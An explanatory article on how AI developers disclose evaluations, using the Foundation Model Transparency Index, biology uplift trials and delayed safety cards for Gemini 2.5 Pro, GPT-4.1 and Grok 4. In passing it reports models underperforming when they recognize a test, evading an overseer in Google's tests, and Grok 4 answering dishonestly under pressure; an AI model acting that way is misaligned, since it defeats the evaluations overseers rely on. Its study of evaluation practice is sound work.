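# Describing, demonstrating, outsourcing and reproducing AI evaluations: four levels of disclosure

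## What each of the four rungs adds

An AI evaluation is a structured test, with a recorded result, of what an AI model can do or what harm it could cause. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and many publish some of the results in an accompanying document, usually called a model card (OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards). Customers, researchers and regulators rely on these documents because they mostly cannot run the tests themselves.

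A developer can disclose an evaluation at four levels, or rungs. In a description, it states in words what it tested or concluded. In a demonstration, it shows the tasks or examples, method, scores and comparison points. In a third-party evaluation, people independent of the developer run or review a test. With external reproducibility, outsiders have what they need to repeat the test and explain any difference in the result. Each rung usually lets outsiders catch errors that could go unnoticed at the one below.

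The indicators behind these levels come from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), a 100-point scorecard for ten AI companies. A developer earns the description point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description" of a model's capabilities or risks. Demonstration requires illustrative examples that people without technical expertise can understand. Third-party evaluation of capabilities or risks must meet three conditions: someone "significantly or fully independent" of the developer has done the work, the results are public, and the developer's own materials refer to them. External reproducibility requires test data that are public, or described fully enough for an outsider to build "a reasonable facsimile", and a protocol detailed enough to resolve any discrepancy between the outsider's result and the developer's.

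"Demonstration" has a broader meaning here than in the index. Here it means showing the evaluation itself, including its measurements. In the index, a few sample conversations in which a model refuses dangerous requests could earn the point for demonstration, even though they don't show how often the model refuses. The index covers precise measurement under a separate indicator.

### One claim on each rung

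Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives novices no meaningful help with a dangerous task. This is a claim about "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. Developers test for uplift with automated question sets, experts who try to get harmful help from the model, and human uplift trials. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such a trial, in which one group works with the model, a control group works without it, and the difference in performance counts as the model's contribution.

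Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a claim of this kind about Beam, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Before the launch, the company gave 20 people with no scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria. The company concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

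If Reflection AI had published only that conclusion, readers would have had a bare description, which is still better than nothing. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz discusses incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' systems. People outside the companies had no way to find out until the companies disclosed the incidents. A description also makes gaps visible. If a model card covers coding and mathematics but not biology, a reader can suspect that the developer never ran the biology tests, and can ask. (EvalEval, a project that collects evaluation results, notes that the absence of a result is not evidence of safety.) But a description doesn't let the reader check much more than that, because a careful trial, a sloppy one and an invented one can all be reported in the same sentence.

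Reflection AI published a fairly full demonstration. Readers can immediately see that the trial had no group working with only the internet. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is a reasonable way to test whether Beam adds to the danger from models that people can already download. It cannot establish that neither model helps, because both might help a good deal.

Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and when nearly everybody fails, a test has little power to separate a harmless model from a moderately helpful one. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person with a score of 56 supplied about 85% of the Kimi group's total. The Beam group's one nonzero score in ten is also weak evidence about the wider population, because a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Reflection AI lists the small sample and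 the lack of laboratory validation among the trial's limitations, but its conclusion is stronger than those limitations allow.

The same document also has results that point the other way. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the best of 13 models, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Both findings can be true, because answering such questions correctly is different from helping a beginner. Reflection AI published both, but a developer that only described its evaluations could have quoted the trial and left out the test. Demonstration makes such selective reporting harder but doesn't rule it out, since a company can still show only the tests that went well. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) lists the strategic choice of tests as one way developers can game evaluations.

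*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of a comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The main measure, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of a workflow for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so access to the models made no detectable difference to completion. Without the internet-only group, readers could have taken the four successes as evidence of safety, because almost everyone failed, or as evidence of danger, because four beginners succeeded. The result does not show that the models were useless. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that a novice with a model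 was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The choice of task matters as much as the choice of control group. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and wet-laboratory studies. A developer could therefore honestly report little uplift or a lot depending on the kind of study it ran, and a reader who never sees the tasks cannot tell which kind that was.

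A demonstration can also expose weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompting, tools or extra training, to bring out the most a model can do. It includes building the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. If testers make little effort, a dangerous model can look harmless. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. A senior author on the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, noted that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped them troubleshoot their experiments. Readers can spot weak elicitation only if the developer documents the set-up, and EvalEval finds complete set-up documentation for only about 3% of the scores it has collected.

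### What outsiders find when they look for themselves

A demonstration still contains only what the developer chose to publish, and a table of invented scores looks just like a table of real ones. An independent evaluator can distinguish invented scores from real ones by running a separate test or reading the raw records. How well the evaluator can do this depends partly on access, which ranges from sending the model questions to inspecting its internal workings.

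Grading errors are a more ordinary problem, and they can be tiny. Reflection AI noticed that some models, when told to mark their answers in a certain format, copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions, which made the grading software treat the answers as missing. The company removed the sign before grading. Otherwise, the affected models would have seemed to know less about pathogens than they did, and readers would have thought the models were safer than they were.

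For a larger example, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined participants' chat transcripts and lab notebooks from the eight-week laboratory trial. In one task, novices had to pick the right DNA fragments before assembling them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that the obstacle was poor manual technique. But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked. This raises the success rate at the bench from 21% to up to 41% and means that much of the failure is attributed to bad advice from the models instead. The trial's headline result stands, but its implications for newer models change considerably,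 because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

Outside evaluators can also give false reassurance, since they may have too little time or reasons to be lenient. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that the companies under evaluation neither own nor govern their evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that the Forum's own members have close ties, through funding and shared staff, to the AI industry and to effective altruism charities. These ties do not prove any particular finding wrong, but they are a reason to want to know who the evaluator was. *Audit Cards* (2025) would have every evaluation report disclose this, along with scope,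 methods, access to resources, the integrity of the process and how others can review it.

External reproducibility removes the dependence on any one evaluator. A sceptic who thinks the prompts were weak or the grader too strict can change them and rerun the test. It also offers the best chance of catching train-test overlap, where test questions or close copies of them appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares this to seeing the exam paper before the exam. Suppose the developer backs its claim with a list of dangerous requests that the model refuses, and the same requests were in its safety training. The model may refuse every request on the list but answer a reworded version. Rerunning the original list would only reproduce the inflated score, so an outsider has to write new requests of the same kind. For this purpose, the index's "reasonable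 facsimile" is more useful than the original questions.

### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much a reassuring report should change a reader's mind. Of 200 models, 100 are safe and 100 are unsafe, so before reading a report, a person should put the chance that a given model is safe at 50%. Safe models get a reassuring report 95% of the time. If unsafe models get one 60% of the time, there will be 95 reassuring reports about safe models and 60 about unsafe ones. A reader holding one of these 155 reports should put the chance that the model is safe at 95/155, or about 61%.

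In general the answer is 0.95 / (0.95 + q), where q is the share of unsafe models that get a reassuring report anyway:

| Unsafe models that get a reassuring report (q) | Belief in safety after reading one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 61% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |

How much a clean report raises belief that a model is safe depends almost entirely on q. If stricter testing also reduced the share of safe models that get clean reports from 95% to 80%, that belief would fall only from 83% to 80% at a q of 20%.

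Each of the four rows counts as a rung only to the extent that it lowers false reassurance (q). An outside evaluator who gets two days and a chat window may barely change q. Some faults also survive every kind of disclosure. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a model that recognizes an uplift trial may underperform in it. Ten laboratories could then repeat the trial perfectly and all get the same wrong answer, which would look like strong evidence but hardly change q.

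### Why the order is imperfect, and who gets to look

A result can be reproducible even if no outsider has tried to reproduce it. Reflection AI reports that Beam scores 62.4% on WMDP-Chem, a set of 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry. The model's weights and the questions can both be downloaded, so anyone with enough computing power could check the score, though perhaps nobody will. An outside expert can also test a model on secret questions and publish a verdict that nobody else can repeat. The index is inconsistent about whether outside testing must have happened. For capabilities and risks, Bommasani and colleagues require that a third party has done an evaluation, but for a model's limitations and safeguards they give the point if outside testing is merely possible.

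A developer can also disclose the same evaluation at different rungs to different audiences. It might tell the public in one sentence that its model gives novices no meaningful help (description), show its chosen evaluator the scores and transcripts (demonstration), and give a government institute everything needed to rerun the trial (reproducibility). ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developers of the model. There are decent reasons to tell the public less. Publishing questions about weapons could help people who want to build them, and published test sets tend to end up in the training data of later models. In Beam's trial, the designers left several key criteria out of the grading rubric so that it could not serve as a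 guide.

If a government institute can repeat the whole trial but publishes nothing, the public still has only one sentence from the developer. How far a member of the public should raise their confidence above 61% depends on whether the institute would speak out if it found that sentence to be false.

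## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index measured the rungs

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the source of the four rungs, also counts how many developers reach each one. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Each has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. Most of the indicators cover matters other than evaluations, such as training data, computing power, terms of use and how many people use the model.

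The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on its flagship model. Two researchers separately decide whether the company's disclosures earn each point, and they settle disagreements by discussion. Their first decisions matched 85% of the time in 2023 and 89% in 2025. Each company then sees its provisional scores and can dispute them before publication. In 2023, eight of the ten companies disputed theirs, and their scores rose by an average of 1.25 points.

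### The 2023 rules

Bommasani and colleagues turned the rungs into separate indicators for a model's capabilities, its risks and its mitigations (changes to the model meant to reduce the risks). For risks, they asked twice about measured evaluations and their reproducibility, once for unintentional harms such as bias and once for intentional harms such as fraud, cyberattacks and weapons design.

The rules for reproducibility were generous. If a developer tested capabilities or risks on a standard benchmark (a widely used set of test questions), the scorers assumed that outsiders could reproduce the result. But outsiders using the same questions can get a considerably different score if their prompts or other details of the set-up differ. A developer could also earn the point by explaining why it could not make an evaluation reproducible. This is reasonable in that a company shouldn't be penalized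 for keeping questions about biological weapons private, but it also means that a company could get the point when nobody outside could repeat its test.

The third-party rule for capabilities and risks was stricter. A company that announced an outside test but kept all the results private received no credit, although the scorers could accept a reason for withholding part of a risk evaluation.

The table shows how many of the ten companies earned each point in 2023.

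| 2023 indicator | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Demonstration by examples | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 6 | 2 for unintentional harm, 0 for intentional | 4 |
| External reproducibility | 5 | 2 for unintentional harm, 1 for intentional | 0 |
| Third-party evaluation | 3 | 4 | 0 |

For capabilities, the number of companies earning each point falls steadily from description to third-party evaluation. For risks, more companies earned the third-party point than the points for their own evaluations. Companies can also skip rungs. Cohere and AI21 Labs earned the third-party point for capabilities without earning the one for evaluation. Only OpenAI earned the point for reproducible tests of intentional harm, though it had not earned the point for the tests themselves. The rule about explanations probably accounts for OpenAI's result.

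Small differences in the rules can change scores a lot. Nine of the ten companies got the third-party point for a model's limitations (things it cannot do), which required only that outside testing be possible. Three got the equivalent point for capabilities.

### What changed in 2025

The index kept the same indicators in 2024, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) introduced 55 new ones, adapted 36 and left only nine unchanged. One reason was that companies had been earning points for useless disclosures. Under the old rules, a developer could get credit for describing a language model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation".

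Wan and colleagues therefore replaced description with a taxonomy. Developers now had to list the capabilities they had specifically tried to improve during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behavior. They also had to list the risks they had considered while developing the model. Wan and colleagues dropped the separate indicators for demonstration, but little was lost because the indicators for measured evaluations remained.

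For reproducibility, a developer now had to publish the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the evaluation. Using a well-known benchmark was no longer enough. Wan and colleagues also added an indicator for whether the developer measured and disclosed train-test overlap.

The new standard seems looser in one respect. The index dropped the third-party indicators for capabilities and mitigations, and its two new ones for risks cover which outsiders tested the model before deployment and which ones the developer contracted to evaluate risks. The paper's definitions do not mention the outsiders' findings. A developer could apparently earn a point by naming a respected evaluator without publishing any of its findings, which would not have earned a point in 2023.

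The 2025 edition covers 13 companies, and this many earned each point:

| 2025 indicator | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Evaluation results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Contracted outside evaluators named | no indicator | 5 | no indicator |
| Code and prompts published | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Train-test overlap disclosed | 0 | no indicator | no indicator |

Every company except Midjourney, which makes image models, published capability results when it released its model. Only AI21 Labs and IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to check the results. No company disclosed train-test overlap, so readers could not tell from any developer's own documents how much its scores reflected ability rather than test questions the model had seen in training.

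Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported risk evaluations at release. Those four and Amazon named outside evaluators they had contracted. Wan and colleagues' percentages for the risk indicators as a group imply that only IBM and Writer earned the point for disclosing who had tested the model before deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI missed it, although both had named contracted evaluators. Outsiders could reproduce only IBM's risk evaluation.

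Readers might most want to check the mitigations, because a developer's case for releasing a risky model often depends on them. Eight companies listed their mitigations, and five of these showed which risk each one was supposed to reduce. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their mitigations worked, and none published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

### Why capability results are easier to find

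Wan and colleagues attribute the difference between capabilities and risks to companies' incentives. Good capability scores help sell a model, while results about risk could increase the company's liability and make customers harmed by the model more likely to sue.

This fits the gap between the 12 companies that published capability results and the four that published risk results. It could also explain why nine companies listed risks, because a list commits a company to very little, while a measured failure rate might help a plaintiff show that the company knew about a problem. But the index records what companies disclose, not why, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

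The sales motive doesn't explain why so few capability results are reproducible. If companies publish scores to win customers, they might be expected to welcome checks that make the scores more believable. Perhaps most customers don't ask for such checks. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses building products on a model want more information than ordinary consumers do, because they take on some of the model's risks. The two companies that published code and prompts for their capability tests, AI21 Labs and IBM, both sell mainly to businesses, but so do Amazon and Writer, which didn't publish this material.

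### Why the averages are hard to compare

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Much of this rise and fall could come from changes in the method.

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the next edition they asked companies to submit reports addressing all 100 indicators. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), companies disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The public learned something new, but part of the improvement happened because the researchers asked. There was very little progress on evaluations of mitigations.

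The indicators changed in 2025, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. Five of ten companies met the indicator for reproducible capability evaluations in 2023, and two of 13 did in 2025. But a developer that reported scores on standard benchmarks in both years, without releasing its code or prompts, would have passed in 2023 and failed in 2025. The two figures therefore can't establish that reproducibility got worse.

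Comparing only the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions helps only a little, because the questions changed between editions. Seven of the nine scored lower and two (IBM and Writer) scored higher. Specific disclosures that disappeared are better evidence of decline. For example, Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, and OpenAI named its compute provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

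### How much the scores depend on taking part

For the 2024 edition, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers approached submitted reports. In 2025, seven of 23 did. The researchers wrote reports themselves for six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The remaining ten, among them Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, have no score. Of the companies that declined, one said its team was too busy and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

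Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not. They may be more open, but they could also use the report to release information that no outsider could have found. The dispute stage also raised scores by an average of almost ten points, much more than in 2023. A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive or that it spent little time on the index.

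This problem is worst for training data and computing power. Wan and colleagues found that on 59% of the indicators in that part of the index, only companies with their own reports earned points, compared with 17% in the part that includes evaluations. The evaluation counts are therefore probably more reliable than the total scores, since companies usually publish their test results somewhere the researchers can find them.

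In 2025 the researchers had an AI agent search for disclosures by the six companies that had not submitted reports. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the human team had overlooked. The humans found more than the agent on eight, and they made all the scoring decisions. In 2023 people searched without an agent, so some of the zeros from that year may be mistakes.

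Lambert and three co-authors had already complained about this in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023). One example was BLOOMZ, an open model that lost points for information available in papers linked from its documentation. They rescored it at 87%, well above the 54% that the index gave its top company that year. All four acknowledged that they or their institutions had been involved in the project.

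Their larger objection was that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They argued that a company could raise its score by hiring people to write something about every indicator, without disclosing much of value. They also pointed out that outsiders cannot verify many claims about a model whose weights are secret. The objection is strong against the 2023 points for description, which a company could earn with a few vague sentences, but weaker against the 2025 rule for reproducibility, because written descriptions cannot substitute for code and prompts.

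### IBM's 95 and the limits of yes-or-no points

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition. OpenAI scored 35 and xAI 14. It would be a mistake to conclude that IBM is almost three times as open as OpenAI about its evaluations. The percentages that Wan and colleagues publish make it possible to separate the 14 indicators on capabilities, risks and mitigations from the other 86:

| Company | Total score (of 100) | Points on capabilities, risks and mitigations (of 14) |
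|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 |
| Writer | 72 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 8 |
| Google | 41 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8 |
| Meta | 31 | 3 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 |

(One passage in the paper puts Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but the published average works out only with 46 and 31.)

On these 14 indicators, IBM still comes first, but by a much smaller margin. Anthropic and OpenAI move ahead of Writer, which earned most of its 72 points on other subjects, such as the computing power it used and who its customers are. OpenAI earned twice as many points as Google on these indicators, though their totals are similar.

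Even the narrower comparison leaves out a lot, because each indicator is worth either one point or nothing. Bommasani and colleagues chose this system because it is simpler and less subjective, and they accepted the loss of useful detail. IBM got its point for risk evaluations with a disclosure that lists seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87, for subjects such as deception, violence and leaks of personal information. The scores are for Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, but the flagship model in the index is Granite 3.3. Anthropic and OpenAI also got one point each for their risk evaluations, though their tests may have been much more demanding.

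IBM's tests were probably also easier to publish. The company estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build, and releasing prompts that check whether such a model produces violent or discriminatory text poses little danger. A developer that tests whether a much stronger model can help someone make a virus has a better reason to keep its prompts private. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also did not publish the necessary code and prompts for ordinary tests of coding or mathematics, where that reason doesn't apply.

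The Stanford institute that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which could raise concerns about favoritism. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say they did not affect the scores. Google's score of 41 shows no sign of favoritism. IBM's high score seems to be due more to effort than to favoritism. Almost all of its disclosures follow the format of the examples the researchers sent out, and on six indicators it disclosed information that no other company did.

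The 2025 edition came out on December 9, 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Bommasani and colleagues' website for the index still listed it as current in July 2026, and no later edition appears to have followed. The 2025 edition's counts describe flagship models as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all of which now have successors.

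## Description withheld or delayed: Gemini 2.5 Pro and other releases of 2025

Wan and colleagues credited four developers with reporting risk evaluations when they released their flagship models, and Google was not one of them. In spring 2025 the public could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 22 days before the company published even a short description of its safety tests. OpenAI and xAI also released models without such a description that year. All three companies had made voluntary promises about this kind of disclosure, so critics accused them of breaking those promises. Whether they did depends largely on what "release", "frontier" and "significant" mean.

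### Two promises without a deadline

Google and several other companies made a set of commitments at the White House in July 2023. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. The scope is narrow, covering only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text does not define "significant".

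On May 21, 2024, around the time of an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to a second set of commitments. They included xAI, which had not joined the first. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the text. Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks "before deploying" it. Under paragraph VII, they are publicly transparent about how they do so, unless this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. Under paragraph VIII, they explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments take part. The text defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals the best falls under the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones.

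Neither text sets a deadline for publication, so a company that tests a model, launches it and publishes the results a month later has not clearly broken the wording of either. The delay is harder to reconcile with the purpose, because the companies at the White House acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March to August

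Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the announcement did not contain the word "safety". Within days, Google offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published the card or answered questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

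Google gave its main defense on April 3, almost five months before the parliamentarians attacked it in their letter. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that the model was an "experimental" release. Google's practice was to release such a model in a limited way, collect feedback, improve it, and publish the model card at the production launch.

This argument has some merit, because models do change between versions. When Google replaced the March version in May, the score on one coding benchmark rose from 70.4% to 75.6%, while the score on a mathematics competition fell from 86.7% to 83.0%. But a release to hundreds of millions of people is not limited in any ordinary sense. Google also said it had already run the safety tests, so it could have published the results and noted which version they covered.

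The first card further undermines the argument, because the wait had not produced a different model to describe. Google published the card on April 16 for a model called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but the benchmark scores in it came from the experimental version of March 25. Google later corrected the name in the card to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)".

Google added detailed risk results on April 28, 34 days after the release. It launched a second preview on May 6 (Kilpatrick, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*) and updated the card to cover it three days later. A longer technical report followed in late June.

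In an August 29 letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI UK, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, of breaching the Seoul commitments. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI UK, 2025) argues that a model "has been deployed in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it. The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timetable for safety reports on future models, and say for each model which outsiders tested it and when.

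Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5. But Google had given the institute access only after March 25. The company also named three other outside testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

That admission does not settle whether Google broke paragraph I, which calls for considering external evaluations only "as appropriate". The case that it broke paragraph VIII is stronger. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls Google's silence an explicit violation. "Explicit" goes a little too far, because the paragraph doesn't require a company to name every tester of every model. But Google hardly explained how governments are involved when it left direct questions about government testing unanswered, and the public waited 157 days for the testers' names.

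### What Google eventually published

The 16 April version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives a fairly full demonstration of the model's capabilities, with scores on 12 benchmarks, whatever scores were available for five rival models, and notes on how many attempts each model had. The much thinner safety section lists human red teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit bad behavior) and tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, but gives no results for either. The card does not mention outside testers.

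The only safety numbers were five automated scores, each given as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Such figures are hard to interpret without the starting level, because a drop of 3.6 percentage points in violations could be a fall from 40% to 36.4% or from 4% to 0.4%.

By May 9 some of these numbers had changed considerably, although the model and the baseline were the same:

| Automated test of the March version | Change reported April 16 (points) | Change reported May 9 (points) |
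|---|---|---|
| Violations in text | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Violations in several languages | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Violations in answers about images | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6 | +4.3 |

Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) attributes the changes to improved evaluations and warns against comparing its figures with those in earlier cards. That is reasonable, but most of the reported improvement on images disappeared when Google changed the test. Readers of the April card could not have known that the result depended so heavily on the test used.

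The May version is far better because it covers four kinds of severe risk and has numbers for most of them. In cybersecurity, the March model solved 75 of 76 easy hacking challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. It passed 2 of 5 tests of acting without an overseer noticing, and 2 of 11 tests of understanding and changing its own situation. For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google summarized experts' judgments in words and charted scores on multiple-choice tests.

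Publishing this much also lets readers find problems. Google corrected the model's average score on automated AI research to 0.73, measured against a good human-written solution. But the text still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, and Google doesn't explain how to reconcile the two figures.

The most important result is that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's alert threshold for helping people carry out major cyberattacks. Google sets its alert thresholds well below its "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The model reached no critical level, but Google considered it possible that a revision within months would reach the one for cyberattacks, and said it was speeding up its work on safeguards.

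It is unclear whether Google knew this on March 25. In the May card, the company writes that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. In April it had listed the Frontier Safety Framework tests among activities "held prior to release", but it had removed those words by May 9. This may have been only an editorial change. It is also possible that Google released the model based on its predecessor's results and found out about the cyber alert afterwards.

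The May card mentions "third party external testers" without naming them, and Google states that the results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come only from its internal tests. Google did no open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks itself and relied on the external testers for this, so readers learned neither who the testers were nor what they found.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

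OpenAI, by contrast, announced that it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1, because the model was "not a frontier model" and OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports this reason.

The scores support OpenAI's position. In the comparison Google published in May, GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark, while OpenAI's o3 solved 69.1% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70.3%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% and o3 83.3%. A model this far behind falls outside the White House commitments, and probably outside the Seoul ones too.

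The test is less clear for a model near the top, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Google's first card, it led its rivals on the science questions but trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on software engineering and GPT-4.5 on factual accuracy. The White House text leaves the company to decide whether such results make a model "overall" more powerful. Google could hardly have argued that its model was out of scope after advertising that it led by meaningful margins, but a company that advertised more modestly could.

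The frontier also moves. The White House text gives GPT-4 as an example of the frontier in 2023, and GPT-4.1 is almost certainly stronger. So a model that would have needed a report in 2023 no longer needed one in 2025, although it was no less dangerous.

An exemption for lesser models has a real justification, since new dangers are most likely to appear first in the strongest models and thorough testing is expensive. But a model's benchmark rank is a poor guide to how easily people can talk it into harmful answers. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as substantially better than GPT-4o at building websites, with paid graders preferring its work 80% of the time. Customers had good reason to switch, and they could have learned from a short card whether GPT-4.1's safeguards were as good as GPT-4o's.

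### Grok 4's card described a changed product

Elon Musk presented xAI's Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, as "better than Ph.D. level", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). After that, xAI could not easily have claimed that the model fell short of the frontier. It made no such claim, but it published no card. Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) reported that Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, gave only a very short, bare description: he said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, wondered publicly which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

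xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date August 20, six weeks after the launch. Nine days later TIME was still reporting that no safety report existed, so either xAI published the card very quietly or it came out after the date printed on it.

xAI's model card for Grok 4 has more numbers on severe risks than Google's first card. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's API and 71% in the consumer product, compared with 22.1% for human experts. On a test that pressures models to lie, Grok 4 answered 43% of the questions dishonestly. For cyberattacks, xAI cites "third-party testing" as evidence that the model remained less capable than a human professional, but doesn't name the tester or give its results.

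The card's main weakness comes from the delay. xAI evaluated the versions "now available to our customers", meaning the product as it stood in August. It credits much of the model's good behavior to its system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message) and to filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. But xAI had rewritten its prompts after the launch, when users noticed Grok looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, and the card doesn't show when the filters were added. Readers therefore can't tell how well protected the model was at launch, and by the time the card came out, the public had spent about six weeks using a model that scored far higher than human experts in virology.

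### What readers lose by waiting

The delays probably made little difference to most users, since few people read a model card before they ask a chatbot a question. They matter more to researchers, journalists and officials, who can press a developer for better tests once they have something to criticize. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who found the first card "meager". Eleven days later, Google published the detailed risk results. The criticism may not have caused this, because Google had already promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". But if the first card had come out on March 25, critics could have started asking about the missing results three weeks earlier.

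A late document is also weaker evidence that testing influenced the decision to release. If results come out with the model, the developer must have had them by then. Otherwise, readers have to take the developer's word for the order of events, and Google changed its wording about that order.

There is no sign that anyone was harmed because these cards were late. That is only mildly reassuring, because early publication matters most when the results are bad, which is also when a developer has the most to gain by waiting.

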